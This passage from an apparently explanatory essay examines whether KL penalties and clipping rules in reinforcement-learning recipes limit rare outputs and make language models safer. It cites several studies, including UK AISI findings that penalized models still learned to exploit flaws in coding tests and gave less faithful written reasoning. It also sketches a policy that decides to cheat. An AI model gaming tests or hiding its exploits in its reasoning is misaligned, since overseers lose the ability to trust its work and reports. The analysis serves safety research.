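| Rule | A one-in-a-million token can rise to | A 99% token can fall to |
|---|---|---|
| Exact ratio bound, ε = 0.2 | 1.2 in a million | 98.8% |
| GRPO clipping, 0.8 to 1.28 | 1.28 in a million | 79% |
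| BandPO, chi-squared limit of 0.1 | 0.03% | 96% |
| DPPO, KL threshold of 0.05 | 4.9% | 92% |
| BandPO, KL limit of 0.1 | 9.5% | 87% |
| DPPO, total variation threshold of 0.15 | 15% | 84% |

The exact bound barely lets the 99% token fall, because all the other tokens together can rise only from 1% to 1.2%.

Under DPPO's total variation rule, the token from the earlier calculation could pass 50% in four rounds instead of 54. In the table, DPPO and BandPO restrict the common token more than GRPO clipping does, and the rare token much less. This may well be right for stability, but it removes a limit on rare outputs that was a side effect of PPO.

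### Who still penalizes distance from a fixed reference

Lambert describes a small, constant KL penalty as normal in modern RLHF, but says that many recipes for training on checkable answers have none. His explanation is that automatic checkers are much less prone to overoptimization than reward models. For models that use tools over many turns, he reports the following:

- **GLM-5** removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement".
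- **Kimi** models from K2 to K3 use no KL penalty and no reference policy.
- **TMax**, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, which Lambert co-wrote, sets β to zero. A small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward.
- **Open-instruct**, an open training codebase, has a constant β of 0.05, though one of its public runs, on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, used zero.

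Accounts of Kimi's training differ. The UK AI Security Institute wrote in June 2026 that DeepSeek and Kimi both include a KL-style penalty or something equivalent. Part of the disagreement may be over which policy the penalty is measured against. According to Yao and colleagues, Kimi k1.5 and k2.5 penalize the squared logarithm of the ratio between the model's probabilities and those of the sampling policy, which limits each update without tying the model to a fixed reference.

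Developers of the leading proprietary models generally don't publish these details, and UK AISI says it is not publicly known whether they use KL penalties. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any guarantee based on a fixed reference could apply to those models.

A KL penalty in a training recipe may also constrain the model less than the name suggests. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reference is usually the model before reinforcement learning, but it can be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning, in which case the density ratios allowed at successive stages multiply. The original form of GRPO adds the KL term to the training loss using the same expression as the RLHF experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues. Unless the code corrects for this, the term acts like KL in the opposite direction.

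### How much safety the penalty supplies

People on AI safety forums disagree about whether dropping the KL penalty matters. Some see a KL penalty towards a pretrained model as a more elegant form of quantilization. They consider the pretrained model a reasonably safe starting point and think limited optimization preserves most of its sensible behavior. They also worry that developers would feel free to drop the penalty, having adopted it to keep outputs from turning to gibberish and not for safety, and Lambert's examples suggest that some have done so.

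A related argument is that training in small steps favours unsurprising actions. On this view, a model trained this way and asked to get someone out of a burning building would not blow the building up unless it had already been rewarded for similar strategies.

Sceptics reply that the penalty mostly constrains individual sentences. It keeps the text fluent, but a model can still write pages of natural prose leading up to a decision to cheat. If the reference model decides to cheat in one of every thousand responses and then writes ordinary text, a policy that always decides to cheat and then writes the same way has a KL divergence from the reference of only ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats, however long the response is.

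The comparison with quantilization also overstates how well KL limits rare outputs, because a policy with the same KL divergence as a quantilizer can make a rare output far more likely than the quantilizer could. The argument about small steps is better, but it is weaker if the model can reach a strange strategy through a series of slightly less strange ones.

Lambert cites a finding that reinforcement learning tends to keep a model close to the original even without a penalty, and that this closeness predicts how well the model retains its other skills. But closeness here means a low KL(π_ref‖π), which is little evidence of whether rare outputs have become common.

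There is little direct evidence on whether the KL penalty improves safety, and most of it supports those who doubt that it does. UK AISI found that models trained with a KL penalty of β = 0.02 still learned to exploit flaws in coding tests, and that their written reasoning reflected the exploits less faithfully than it did without the penalty. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had about the same effect on the true reward as stopping training early.

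But Laidlaw and colleagues found that almost any penalty prevented the worst exploitation if its coefficient was large enough, so the small coefficients in current recipes may be much of the problem. Open-instruct sets β to 0.05. In the earlier example, where rewards ranged from 0 to 1, that value raised the mistaken output's probability from one in a million to 99.8%. Real recipes rescale their rewards, so the comparison is only rough.
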